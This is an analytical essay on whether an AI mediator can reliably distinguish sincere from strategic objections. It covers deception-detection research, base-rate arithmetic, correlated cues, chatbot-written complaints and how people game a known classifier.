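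Across the two studies, people changed their answers to controversial choices about 10% to 18% of the time. On easy choices, where nearly everyone agreed, they gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. An earlier study that Boerstler and colleagues cite found that 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

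These percentages understate how often an AI would find someone inconsistent, because it would typically compare two answers. If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, her answers on two occasions will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they repeated it (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the pair described above, for example). The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of the patients, and used those weights to calculate how close each choice was for that person. People's answers were less stable when the two patients scored nearly the same (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43).

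Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. In the larger study, two models of the same person from different days agreed on about 80% of possible choices on average, against 73% for models of two different people. The method itself causes some of that disagreement, since models fitted to a simulated person who followed fixed rules without error agreed only 89% of the time. Still, an AI that learned a resident's values from one day's answers could confidently predict choices that she would not make the next day.

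Both samples were small, with 19 people in one study and 52 in the other, and the patients were imaginary. A resident may well be more consistent about her own sleep than about which stranger should get a kidney. On the other hand, participants answered the same question each time, while an AI would usually have to compare answers to questions that were only similar. The reversals could have been real changes of mind or random variation, the two possibilities in the title of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a larger study with the same kind of kidney choices. The difference matters little for screening, because a sincere person could produce either.

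If the same pattern holds for objections, inconsistency is mainly a sign that the choice is close. A resident with v = −30 should give the same answer nearly every time, while one with v = −2 might agree on Monday and refuse on Thursday. If the second resident wavers, an AI has some reason to think a small change to the proposal would win her over, but little reason to think she is bluffing.

A bargainer's contradictions should follow a pattern, because she refuses when refusing could gain her something and agrees when it couldn't. Suppose the AI has records of six similar proposals, and a resident refused the three where she might have got a payment and agreed to the three where she couldn't. Someone undecided, who was equally likely to say yes or no each time, would produce exactly that record once in 64 times. This is much better evidence than a single contradiction, provided the six proposals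 were alike in the other ways that matter to her. If the three that might have brought a payment also involved noise after midnight, she may have refused them because of the noise.

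## What can the stated reasons show?

Most people who object also say why. A false reason is usually easy to give, but a stated reason is still more useful to an AI than a bare refusal because it implies a prediction. If a resident objects to a project only because of its noise, she should stop objecting when the project becomes quiet. The AI can test this by proposing a quieter version.

### Removing the stated ground

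Suppose the AI wants to send each flat's hourly electricity readings to an energy company in exchange for a discount on every resident's bill. One resident refuses, saying the readings would show when she is at home. The AI changes the proposal so that the company receives only a total for the whole building, and the discount stays the same. If privacy was her only reason for refusing, she should now agree.

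Testing an objection by removing the stated harm is better for sincere objectors than charging a fee, because they get relief without having to pay to prove the harm. If the objector was bluffing, the AI has made a small change that nobody needed.

Suppose that 20% of such objections are feigned and that the two groups respond as follows.

| Her response to the change | Sincere objectors | Feigners | Probability of feigning afterwards | What it supports |
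|---|---|---|---|---|
| She agrees | 50% | 20% | 9% | Privacy was her real reason |
| She says the change doesn't protect her privacy | 20% | 20% | 20% | Neither side, until the AI checks whether she is right |
| She gives a new reason | 15% | 25% | 29% | A pretext, or a second reason |
| She asks for a better parking space | 5% | 30% | 60% | Bargaining, or a request for compensation |
| She still refuses but won't or can't explain | 10% | 5% | 11% | A reason she can't or doesn't want to state |

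If the AI noted only that she still refused, the probability that she is feigning would rise from 20% to 29%. The AI learns more from what she says when she refuses than from the refusal itself.

Even agreement doesn't prove that her original objection was sincere. Suppose the loss of privacy reduced the first version's value to her by only 4 a month, from 10 to 6. She would still have gained from that version, but she refused it to get the one worth 10. Her objection was feigned even though her reason was true. The test is therefore better at detecting pretexts than feigned objections.

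A sincere objector may also fail the test because she has a second reason. Suppose a resident values the loss of privacy at −15 a month and the bulky new meter in her hallway at −12. With the discount of 10, her v is −17. She mentions only privacy, because it bothers her most and seems reason enough. When the AI removes that problem, her v rises to −2, so she still refuses and brings up the meter for the first time. Both reasons were true from the start, even though the second looks like a new excuse.

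New reasons become more suspicious as they accumulate. If she gave a new reason after each of three changes, and each counted as independent evidence, the probability that she is feigning would rise from 20% to 54%. But the reasons may not be independent, because someone who distrusts the energy company will find something wrong with every version while her underlying reason stays the same.

Other people can't put their real reason into words. Eddie Thomas, for example, was "struggling" with his beliefs about making weapons. Someone who objects in order to protect their privacy may have to give it up to explain the objection fully. A resident might be hiding from a violent former partner, or have a sister staying with her in breach of the lease. She would have good reason to give a vague or false answer.

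The AI may also wrongly think it has removed the problem. In a building with ten flats, a total could still show who is at home in August, when nearly everyone else is away. If the resident points this out, the AI should fix the proposal before drawing any conclusion about her.

### Demands unrelated to the reason

The parking space is the strongest cue in the table because someone feigning a privacy concern would value it as much as someone who has one. Sending only the building's total helps only people who mind sharing their own readings. A resident who turns down an effective privacy remedy and asks for parking instead gives the AI some reason to doubt that privacy was the obstacle.

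The cue is much weaker if no remedy exists. If the company needs readings from every flat, a resident who minds sharing hers can only refuse or ask for something else in return.

Turkey's veto over Sweden's entry into NATO shows how hard such demands can be to interpret. A country can join NATO only if every member ratifies its entry. When Sweden and Finland applied in May 2022, Turkey objected that they harboured members of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, and restricted arms sales to Turkey. Both applicants agreed in June to address these complaints. Sweden resumed arms exports, amended its constitution to permit tougher terrorism laws, and made it a crime to take part in a terrorist organisation.

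Turkey approved Finland's entry into NATO in March 2023 but kept delaying Sweden's. In July, President Erdoğan called on the European Union to open the way to Turkish membership first, and in December he linked Sweden's entry to Turkey's purchase of American F-16 fighter jets. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's entry on 23 January 2024. Three days later, the US government approved an F-16 sale worth about $23 billion.

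On one reading, Turkey was a holdout. It had long supported NATO's enlargement, Sweden had done a lot to address its complaints, and it dropped its objection only when it was close to getting F-16s. EU membership and fighter jets also had little to do with Kurdish militants in Stockholm.

On the other reading, the objection was sincere. Turkey had fought the PKK for decades and had complained about Sweden well before 2022. Sweden had changed its laws but refused some of the extraditions Turkey wanted, and PKK supporters still demonstrated there. Turkey also let Finland join about ten months before Sweden, as one would expect if its main complaint was about Sweden, although a sceptic could reply that blocking Sweden alone gave Turkey enough to bargain with. If the objection was sincere, the jets could have been compensation for a complaint that Sweden had only partly resolved.

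Turkey may well have had a real grievance and exaggerated it because it had a veto. To find out, an observer would need to know whether Turkey would have kept Sweden out if it could have gained nothing by doing so.

### Asking the objector to argue the other side

An AI can sometimes test a reason without changing anything. In *Detecting true and false opinions* (2010), Leal, Vrij and colleagues proposed a "devil's advocate" interview for detecting lies about opinions. The interviewer asks someone to argue for the view she claims to hold, then to argue against it. People usually think more about reasons that support their opinions than about reasons against them, so an honest person should answer the first question better. A liar may not, because the second question lets her argue for her real opinion.

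In the first experiment, 17 people told the truth or lied about their opinions. In the second, 25 observers judged the recorded interviews. They found the truth tellers more plausible and more emotionally involved when arguing for their stated view than against it, but saw no clear difference in the liars. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues report in *Outsmarting the Liars* that the method correctly classified 75% of truth tellers and 78% of liars.

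With 17 interviewees, those percentages fit six of eight truth tellers and seven of nine liars being correctly classified. One more mistake about a truth teller would have lowered the figure for that group to 63%. Even if the percentages are right, failing the interview only about triples the odds that a person is lying. If 20% of objections were feigned, failing would raise the probability to 44%, so most people who failed would still be sincere.

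Later, larger studies found a similar pattern. In *Combining the Devil's Advocate Approach and Verifiability Approach to Assess Veracity*, Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2023) interviewed 150 people over Zoom, and the difference in quality between the two answers was again greater for truth tellers. The interviewers also asked for evidence they could check, such as social media posts or the names of people who knew the interviewee's views, but truth tellers offered no more of it than liars.

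Leal, Vrij and colleagues tested another 171 people on subjects such as abortion, immigration and COVID-19 vaccines in *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol* (2026). Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 for eloquence, meaning how plausible, personal and clear it was. When participants argued against their stated view, truth tellers' scores fell by 1.39 points and liars' scores fell by 0.19. Half the participants had first watched an actor argue eloquently for the position they were about to defend. Among those who hadn't, truth tellers and liars did not differ significantly in eloquence, but they did in passion.

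When two groups differ by 0.80 standard deviations, about 79% of one group would score above the other group's average. The study's guide to accuracy incorrectly gives that figure as the share of people classified correctly, which is too high. The measured differences were 0.72 for eloquence and 0.96 for passion. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and half the people are lying, the best cutoff would classify about 64% of people correctly by eloquence and 68% by passion.

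All the published studies come from one laboratory, so Leal and colleagues advise some caution. They also suggest that the method may work only for strong opinions, and may work less well for people who have thought hard about both sides. The experimenters chose topics on which each participant had a strong view.

That limits its use for judging objections. A resident with v = −2 who has weighed the rebuild carefully could argue well for either side, and the AI might take her for a liar. Someone who feigns an objection may also have a genuine complaint, like the resident who wanted a quieter playground. She can speak about the noise with real feeling, whereas the liars in the experiments had to defend a view they rejected.

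### When a chatbot writes the objection

Until recently, a long and carefully argued objection was some evidence of sincerity, because it took an evening to write and a resident who didn't much care would rarely spend that time. Suppose that 60% of sincere objectors and 20% of feigners used to write one. Receiving such a letter would have lowered the probability of feigning from 20% to 8%. If 90% of both groups now send one because a chatbot writes it in a minute, the letter is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 20%. An AI that still relied on the old figures would trust feigners too much.

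The best measurements of this change come from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for one-off tasks. It used a language model to measure how closely each written application addressed the job advertised, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before chatbots became common, more tailored applications took more effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. An application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when most bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250.

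Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, workers had put less effort into the more tailored ones. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of the earlier market without any written signal, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

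*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million applications submitted on the same site in 2023. After the site introduced its AI tool that April, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. An AI might similarly rely more on a resident's history, but it would have little history for someone who had just moved in.

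The size of the effect may not carry over, because employers were looking for ability and an AI would be looking for sincerity. But public bodies also describe effort no longer working as a filter. In November 2026, the *Guardian* reported on a surge of complaints that British officials believed chatbots had written. According to Media Drum World's account of that report, a senior caseworker for a Labour MP said that half her office's emails involved AI. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said that complaints to councils used to run to about two pages and that most were now around ten times as long. The complaints included objections to planning applications. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* notes that the time and research a complaint once required had discouraged spurious ones.

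It is uncertain how much of the increase in complaints is due to AI, because officials mostly identify AI-written text by its length, layout and stock phrases. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British bodies that investigate complaints. The numbers had broadly risen over three years, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in the rise.

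Longer objections also make it harder to test sincerity by changing the proposal. Guidance from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, titled *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that AI-written requests can be repetitive and make it harder to identify what the person wants. If a chatbot gives a resident twenty grounds for objecting and she cares about only one, the AI proposing the action could resolve the other nineteen without affecting her objection. If she is feigning, she can switch to another ground each time the AI resolves one.

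Dealing with every ground takes time, and an objector may want that delay. Long submissions held up wind farm planning in the Estonian municipality of Põhja-Pärnumaa, according to ERR News' *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions*. The municipality couldn't proceed until it had responded to people's opinions, and its head, Madis Koit, said this could mean answering hundreds of AI-generated questions. He thought it was no longer "a fair fight" if someone's goal was to derail a project. But someone who wants to derail a wind farm may sincerely oppose it, and people can use this tactic whether v is positive or negative.

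The UK Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, has responded with guidance, published on 23 September 2026, that asks people who use AI to disclose what they used it for, which passages it affected, and what checks they made. They must also take responsibility for accuracy. *AI In Planning Casework*, a law firm's commentary (Haycock, 2026), points out that the guidance isn't binding. An AI could also learn from a declaration only who chose the words, not whether the objector means them.

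Haycock adds that many people used to sign one letter, but AI now makes it easy to send many nearly identical ones. Planning inspectors can cope with this because one good point can outweigh a hundred poor ones, no matter who makes it. An AI under the unanimity rule can't rely on the quality of the points as easily, because one person's objection counts even if she argues it badly.

### People who couldn't write an objection before

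The effort of writing was never a fair test of how much people cared, because it also kept out committed people who worked nights, spoke little English or found official forms intimidating. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that complicated procedures have deterred people with legitimate grievances, and sees an opportunity for AI to help with them. One MP's head of office, whose team was exhausted by the volume of mail, still accepted that AI could help people who struggle to describe their problems.

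The Freelancer.com data support this to some extent. Cui and colleagues found that the AI tool improved tailoring most for workers whose earlier letters had been less tailored. This helped those workers, but it also narrowed the differences between letters, which made the letters less informative to employers.

If an AI treats silence as consent, letting people use chatbots to write their objections could have a large benefit. Suppose 100 residents sincerely oppose a proposal and each must object in writing. If 60 manage it alone and 90 manage it with a chatbot, 30 more people can use the veto the rule is meant to give them. The AI knows less about each objection but hears from far more of the people it would otherwise have harmed. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* warns organisations that a complaint written with AI may still have merit and that they should handle it like any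 other.

The AI can recover some of the lost evidence by talking to the objector. In *When AI writes the complaint*, Bowles advises lawyers to speak to the person where they can, to find out what the real issue is. Where they can't, she suggests writing back to say what the issues appear to be and asking the person to confirm.

An AI could ask the resident with twenty grounds which of them would make her refuse on its own, and what change would lead her to agree. If she says that sending only the building's total would satisfy her, the AI can make that change and see whether she agrees. She might still think of another objection a week later, such as the meter in her hallway, so the AI should ask about other problems before it treats her answer as final.

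## How often would an AI's judgment be wrong?

An AI could use software to judge from a resident's wording whether she means the reasons she gives. Researchers have worked on such software for 25 years, so there is plenty of evidence about how often it errs.

### Telling lies from words

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled the results of 3,653 models on 97 datasets. They estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) when half the statements are lies. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people without special methods do little better. Coding statements by hand, or interviewing people in ways that make lying harder, reaches 70% or 71%. Because such different approaches reach similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suspect that 70% to 75% is a ceiling under current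 research practice.

Large language models haven't raised it. Smaller language models did 3.5 percentage points better than older statistical methods, probably because researchers had trained them further on examples of lies. Large models, which researchers mostly just prompted, did 1.2 points worse. (The literature search ended in March 2025, so it missed the newest models.)

Even 74.4% is probably an overestimate. Researchers tested only about a quarter of the models on a dataset other than the training one, and accuracy there was up to 4.7 points lower. Only 12.46% of the 289 reports used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, such as descriptions of a video. More often, researchers told participants to lie or be honest and assumed that they complied, which may inflate accuracy by 5.7 points. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of genuine reviews from TripAdvisor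 and fake ones written by paid crowd workers. A model can tell these apart by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying.

The subject matter is also a poor match for objections. Fake reviews were the task in 41.52% of the reports and past experiences in 15.92%. Someone who invents a hotel stay has to make up details such as the room and the breakfast. A resident who feigns an objection to delivery vans can truthfully say that the vans are noisy, and she lies only about what she wants. Software that detects one kind of lie may fail on another. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that could detect false opinions did no better than chance on false intentions.

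*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) comes closer to the problem of objections. Its participants argued in German or English for claims such as "camels store water in their humps" and reported whether they believed them. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion was true. In two of the three collections of arguments, participants stated their beliefs before and after writing, in case arguing had changed their minds.

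On these texts, every type of model did about as well as guessing. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines how many lies a model catches with how often it is right when it labels a text a lie. They averaged this with the same measure for truths. Guessing scores about 0.5. The best prompts for large language models scored between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from one that scored higher because the model labeled everything deceptive. On a different collection, of true and false opinions, the best models reached nearly 0.8, but Velutharambath and colleagues suspect the models were picking up quirks of that collection.

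This result is more relevant than the pooled average because a person who feigns an objection also argues for a position she doesn't hold. The match is imperfect, though, because the writers had little at stake and were following instructions. A resident who wants 50 has chosen to bluff and may give herself away in ways they didn't.

### Truth bias

A judge has a truth bias if it calls most statements true regardless of whether they are. The large language models in Velutharambath and colleagues' study did this consistently when given a simple prompt. Their explanations tended to treat accurate facts and personal opinions as signs of honesty, and a feigned objection can easily contain both. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the smaller models shifted toward calling texts deceptive. The truth bias returned in larger models, and accuracy barely improved.

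In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether expert knowledge would help large language models detect deception. They gave four models the core principles of seven theories of deception, sometimes with relevant passages from the research literature, and had them judge whether 700 statements were true. The models were right 54.6% of the time, and the passages made no difference. Since 416 of the statements were true, judging every statement to be true would have been right 59.4% of the time, which is better than the models did with any of the theories.

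The choice of theory greatly affected how often the models' verdict was "lie". The last column below, calculated from the study's results, gives the likelihood ratio of that verdict.

| Theory in the prompt | Truths judged true | Lies judged false | Likelihood ratio of "lie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory: people are mostly honest | 88.7% | 12.8% | 1.1 |
| Details and complications: honest accounts are richer | 54.8% | 64.6% | 1.4 |
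| Verifiability approach: honest people give details that others could check | 39.4% | 78.3% | 1.3 |

The models labelled 61% of honest speakers as liars when using the verifiability approach and 11% when using truth-default theory. In both cases, a verdict of "lie" was weak evidence that the speaker was lying. Whoever writes an AI's prompt could therefore greatly change how many sincere objectors it dismisses without making it much better at distinguishing them from strategic ones.

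The statements most like preferences were people's true and false opinions about their friends. Accuracy on these was between 50.4% and 54.0% with six of the theories. None of the four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, was among the strongest available when the study came out. A stronger model might do better, but neither study gives much reason to expect it.

### What a flag is worth

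Suppose, generously, that an AI's software works as well on objections as the pooled average, and again that every strategic objection is feigned. The software flags 74.4% of strategic objections and clears 74.4% of sincere ones, so it wrongly flags 25.6% of sincere ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.744 / 0.256, or about 2.9. Out of 1,000 objections, the results would be as follows.

| Share of objections that are strategic | Strategic and flagged | Sincere and flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged objections that are strategic |
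|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 243 | 13% | 2% |
| 20% | 149 | 205 | 42% | 8% |
| 30% | 223 | 179 | 55% | 13% |

A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 25.6% of objections are strategic. If 5% of 1,000 objections were strategic, an AI that believed every objection would make 50 mistakes. An AI that acted on the flags would make 256, and in 243 of those it would dismiss a sincere objection.

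Lie-detection software doesn't seem to adjust enough for how common lies are. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90% of statements are of one kind, either truthful or deceptive, models are right 83.6% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would be right 90%.

Governments met the same problem when they used polygraphs to look for spies among their own employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains how to calculate the number of wrongly accused employees with Bayes' theorem. That number depends on the test's accuracy, the share of employees who are spies, and the score at which an examiner calls a result deceptive. If at most 1 in 1,000 employees is a spy or terrorist, the report estimates that at least hundreds of innocent people would fail for each guilty one, even on optimistic assumptions about accuracy. Feigned objections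 are surely more common than spies, but nobody knows how common, and the table shows how much the AI's error rate depends on their frequency.

A single accuracy figure can also hide a large difference between the two error rates. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained a model on 1,536 true and false statements about people's weekend plans. It was right 66.86% of the time overall, but it correctly identified 80.78% of the lies and only 52.94% of the truths. If 5% of objections were strategic, then at these error rates about 8% of the objections the model flagged would be strategic.

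Having a person check the flags might not help much. In the same study, participants without the software accused only 19% of writers of lying, although they knew that half the statements were false. Some of the other participants chose to pay a small fee for the software's verdict. When it flagged a statement as a lie, they accused the writer 85% of the time, so they overrode few of its mistakes.

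The AI could instead flag only the most suspicious objections, but it would then miss more feigners, much as the Diplomacy lie detector was nearly always right but missed three-quarters of the lies. Suppose the software gives each objection a score, and the scores of sincere and feigned objections follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that flagged only 1% of sincere objectors would catch about 15% of feigners. At a 5% base rate, 45% of the flags would then be right, up from 13% but still less than half.

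### When should the AI dismiss an objection?

Whether 45%, or 55%, is good enough depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that an objection is feigned. Let H be the cost of overriding a sincere objector, and G the cost of honouring a feigned objection. If the AI dismisses the objection, its expected cost is (1 − p) × H. If it honours the objection, the expected cost is p × G. Dismissing is better when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × H, or in other words when

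p > H / (H + G)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If H = 19G, so that wrongly overriding one sincere objector is as bad as giving in to 19 bluffers, the threshold is 95%. The National Research Council suggests deciding when to label an employee deceptive after a polygraph in much the same way, by combining Bayes' theorem with estimates of how bad each error would be.

H and G can't be set by money alone. In the courtyard example, H would be the 30 that the resident with v = −30 loses, and G the 100 that the ten residents forgo if a bluff stops the rebuild. The threshold would then be only 23%, and if 20% of objections were strategic, one flag would raise the probability of a bluff above it. But an AI that weighed losses this way would have little reason to follow a unanimity rule, which is meant to protect the resident from such a trade. H therefore has to include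 more than her loss in money, and how much more is a moral choice. G can also be smaller than 100 if the AI can satisfy the objector cheaply instead of dropping the proposal.

If H = 19G and the base rate is 5%, the odds that an objection is feigned start at 1 to 19 and must reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. That requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 19, or 361. One flag has a ratio of 2.9. The AI would need six independent cues of that strength, since five give a combined ratio of about 207 and a probability of 92%, while six give about 603 and 97%.

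All six cues would have to point towards feigning, which would happen with only 17% of feigners (0.744 to the sixth power). The AI could look for more cues, but each one that pointed towards sincerity would cancel one that pointed towards feigning. The number of cues required also grows quickly as accuracy falls. In the table below, each accuracy figure serves as both the hit rate and the clearance rate.

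| Accuracy | Where it comes from | Flags that are right at a 5% base rate | Flags that are right at a 30% base rate | Cues needed to go from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.4% | Loconte and colleagues' average | 13% | 55% | 6 |
| 69.7% | The same, less 4.7 points for new data | 11% | 50% | 8 |
| 54.6% | Markowitz and Levine's language models | 6% | 34% | 32 |

A single very high score could in theory replace several cues, but with the same bell curves as before, fewer than one feigner in 10,000 would score high enough for a likelihood ratio of 361.

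What people do may be stronger evidence than how they write. Two independent cues would be enough if each were 19 times as common among feigners as among sincere objectors. A record of refusing only when refusal might bring a payment might be that strong, but nobody has measured it. *Lie Detection*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, concludes that even the better methods of detecting lies from words still have detection rates well below what "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires.

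### Why six cues are not six pieces of evidence

Other fields routinely combine cues. Neuropsychologists, for example, use tests to check whether a patient's cognitive test results are valid. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* considers a case in which failing one such test means a 57% chance that the results are invalid. It calls this insufficient and recommends several independent tests, whose likelihood ratios the clinician can multiply.

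The multiplication is correct only if the cues are independent among sincere objectors and also among feigners. Sincere objectors who trip one cue, for example, must be no more likely than the rest to trip another. This is often untrue, because one fact about a person can produce several cues. Suppose a resident distrusts her landlord after years of broken promises, and sincerely objects to his vans. She turns down his first offer of money because she doubts he will pay, and she finds something wrong with every new version of his plan. She also agreed to a neighbour's late-night workshop, because she trusts the neighbour. An AI could count shifting reasons, a rejected offer and an inconsistency as three cues, though it has found only that she distrusts the landlord. If several programs read the same letter, their judgments would overlap even more.

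Even a small overlap between cues makes the combined test much weaker. Suppose that 5% of sincere objectors trip all six cues for some shared reason, and that the cues are independent for everybody else. Each cue still flags 25.6% of sincere objectors and 74.4% of feigners, so testing the cues one at a time would not reveal the overlap. But about 5% of sincere objectors now trip all six, compared with 17% of feigners. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 603 to 3.4, and the probability that a person who trips all six is feigning falls from 97% to 15%. Feigners' cues might overlap too, but even if they overlapped completely, so that 74.4% of feigners tripped all six, the probability would be only 44%. The people who trip all six may also belong disproportionately to certain groups.

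Food scientists who test honey for adulteration face a similar difficulty. *Honey authenticity* describes a cautious rule of counting only one of two findings if they are probably strongly correlated. An AI that followed this rule would be less likely to dismiss people wrongly, but it would seldom have six cues left to count.

The AI could instead measure how much its cues overlap. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows how to do this for repeated medical tests. The method compares their results with a separate gold-standard test that reveals who has the disease, but there is no such test for whether an objection is sincere.

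### Objections with known answers

To measure any of these error rates, researchers would need a large set of objections for which they knew which were sincere. Nobody seems to have one, and real disputes wouldn't provide it. Bluffers have reason to deny bluffing, and accepting a settlement doesn't show that an objection was a bluff, since sincere objectors also settle.

The history of the polygraph suggests that evidence from other kinds of lie is a poor substitute for evidence about insincere objections. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), much of the evidence on polygraphs came from investigations of specific events, such as crimes, where the test could tell lies from truth at rates well above chance. The Academies still concluded that it was too inaccurate for general employee screening.

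Experimental economists can run studies in which people lie and the researchers know who lied. *Experimental economics for machine learning* (Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues, 2024) examined six video datasets that researchers commonly use to train lie detectors and found serious flaws in all of them. In some, nobody knew for certain who had lied. In others, participants lied because the experimenter told them to and had nothing to gain.

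In one experiment, students rolled a die in private and reported the number over a video call. Reports of 1 to 5 paid that many euros, and a 6 paid nothing. A second camera filmed the die, but the person on the call never saw that recording, and the students knew this. Of the 96 participants with usable data, 36 overstated their roll. The students chose whether to lie for money, and the recording let the researchers label every statement as true or false with certainty. Software that used the students' faces and voices to detect lies was right 67% of the time.

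A similar study of objections could assign people known payoffs. Ten participants might each receive a private card showing how much money they would gain or lose if a proposal went ahead, such as +10 or −30. Anyone could block the proposal and explain why in writing, and an AI mediator could offer compensation. An objection from someone with a positive card would count as feigned. If an objector named an amount, the researchers could compare it with her card to see whether she had exaggerated.

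Some groups should play under a different rule, in which a refusal is final and no offer can follow. Participants with positive cards who still refuse under that rule aren't bargaining. They may think it unfair that others gain more, in which case their objection is sincere and judging by the card alone would mislabel it as strategic. Comparing refusals under the two rules would also help estimate how many people feign objections when it might benefit them, at least in the experiment.

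The researchers should then fix the software, as Loconte and colleagues recommend, and test it on new participants and new proposals. They should report the hit rate and the clearance rate separately, and how often the cues occur together in each group. To reach a likelihood ratio of 361, an AI that requires six cues and catches 17% of feigners must wrongly dismiss no more than about 1 in 2,100 sincere objectors. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 6,400 sincere objections with no false dismissals.

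A participant whose card is marked −30 also has no real nuisance to describe, such as a van reversing under her bedroom window at night, so sincere and feigned objections might look more alike than they do in life. Researchers could use real nuisances instead. They might first ask each participant whether she would sit through half an hour of traffic noise for 5 euros, and make clear that her answer is final. Later, they could offer a group the same terms and let people bargain. Someone who had accepted the noise for 5 euros and now refused would probably be feigning. The labels would be less certain than with cards, because people sometimes change their minds with nothing to gain, as they did in the kidney study.

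## How would people adapt once they know they are screened?

An experiment like that would measure error rates for people who don't know what the software looks for. Residents who dealt with the same AI for years would gradually find out, and some would change what they let it see.

Suppose (with invented figures) that 100 residents object to a proposal and 20 of them are feigning. The AI's test flags 15 of the feigners and 8 of the 80 sincere objectors, so 65% of its flags are right. Then people learn how the test works, and 12 of the 15 flagged feigners find a way to pass it. The sincere objectors don't adapt because they don't think they have anything to hide. The test now flags 3 feigners and the same 8 sincere objectors, so only 27% of its flags are right.

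The likelihood ratio of a flag has fallen from 7.5 to 1.5. If the AI kept using the old ratio, it would still treat flagged objections as probably feigned, and nearly three-quarters of the people it dismissed would be sincere.

The AI couldn't discover this by counting flags. The count would be the same in a much better outcome, where the 12 feigners stop objecting because they expect to get caught.

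| | Before people know the test | 12 feigners learn to pass | 12 feigners give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Feigners flagged | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Sincere objectors flagged | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Flags that are right | 65% | 27% | 27% |
| Unflagged objections that are feigned | 6% | 19% | 6% |

The test is a good deterrent if the feigners give up, even though most of its flags are wrong, but it is nearly useless if they learn to pass. The number of flags falls from 23 to 11 in both cases, so the AI can't use it to tell which has happened. The total number of objections differs, but it also varies from one proposal to the next, so the AI could easily misread it.

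### When is it worth gaming a test?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their observable features. Contestant reads the rule and may change his features at a cost. Jury then applies the rule to the changed features but wants a verdict that fits the original ones. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he makes the lowest-cost change that gets him accepted if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

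Hardt and colleagues give the example of the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this number to choose pupils, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this "gaming", though it needn't involve a lie.

Jury, here the AI, can allow for gaming when it writes the rule. Suppose that residents who complained about noise at least three times last year are sincere when they object to noise, and that the rest are feigning. Each complaint takes up time worth 10, and a resident gains 50 if the AI believes her. If the AI announces that it will believe anyone with three complaints, a feigner with none will make three, spending time worth 30 to gain 50. But nobody will make five extra complaints, because the time spent would be worth as much as the gain. The AI can therefore require seven. A resident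 who already has three will add four more and pass, while one who has two would need five more and won't bother.

The higher requirement sorts people perfectly, but a sincere resident with three complaints must make four extra, pointless ones, at a cost of 40. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to deserving people of getting a correct verdict the "social burden", and finds a trade-off between this burden and the institution's accuracy. An AI that looked only at its error rate would miss this burden.

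The method also relies on knowing how much of a burden each change would be for people. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced the setting of an experiment by Hardt and colleagues, in which guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that ignored gaming was right 81% of the time when nobody gamed it, and about 54% when people could. A classifier that correctly anticipated the gaming was right about 80% of the time. But the researchers had specified the burden of each change themselves. An AI would have to guess how much an evening is worth to each resident.

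### When some people are better at it

Residents who are retired or who write complaints for a living can add four complaints more easily than others can. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes each person by her natural action and her gaming ability. Her natural action is what she would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and her gaming ability is how easily she can do more than that. In a later summary, Frankel and Kartik count her skill, how much she stands to gain, and her willingness to cheat as part of her gaming ability.

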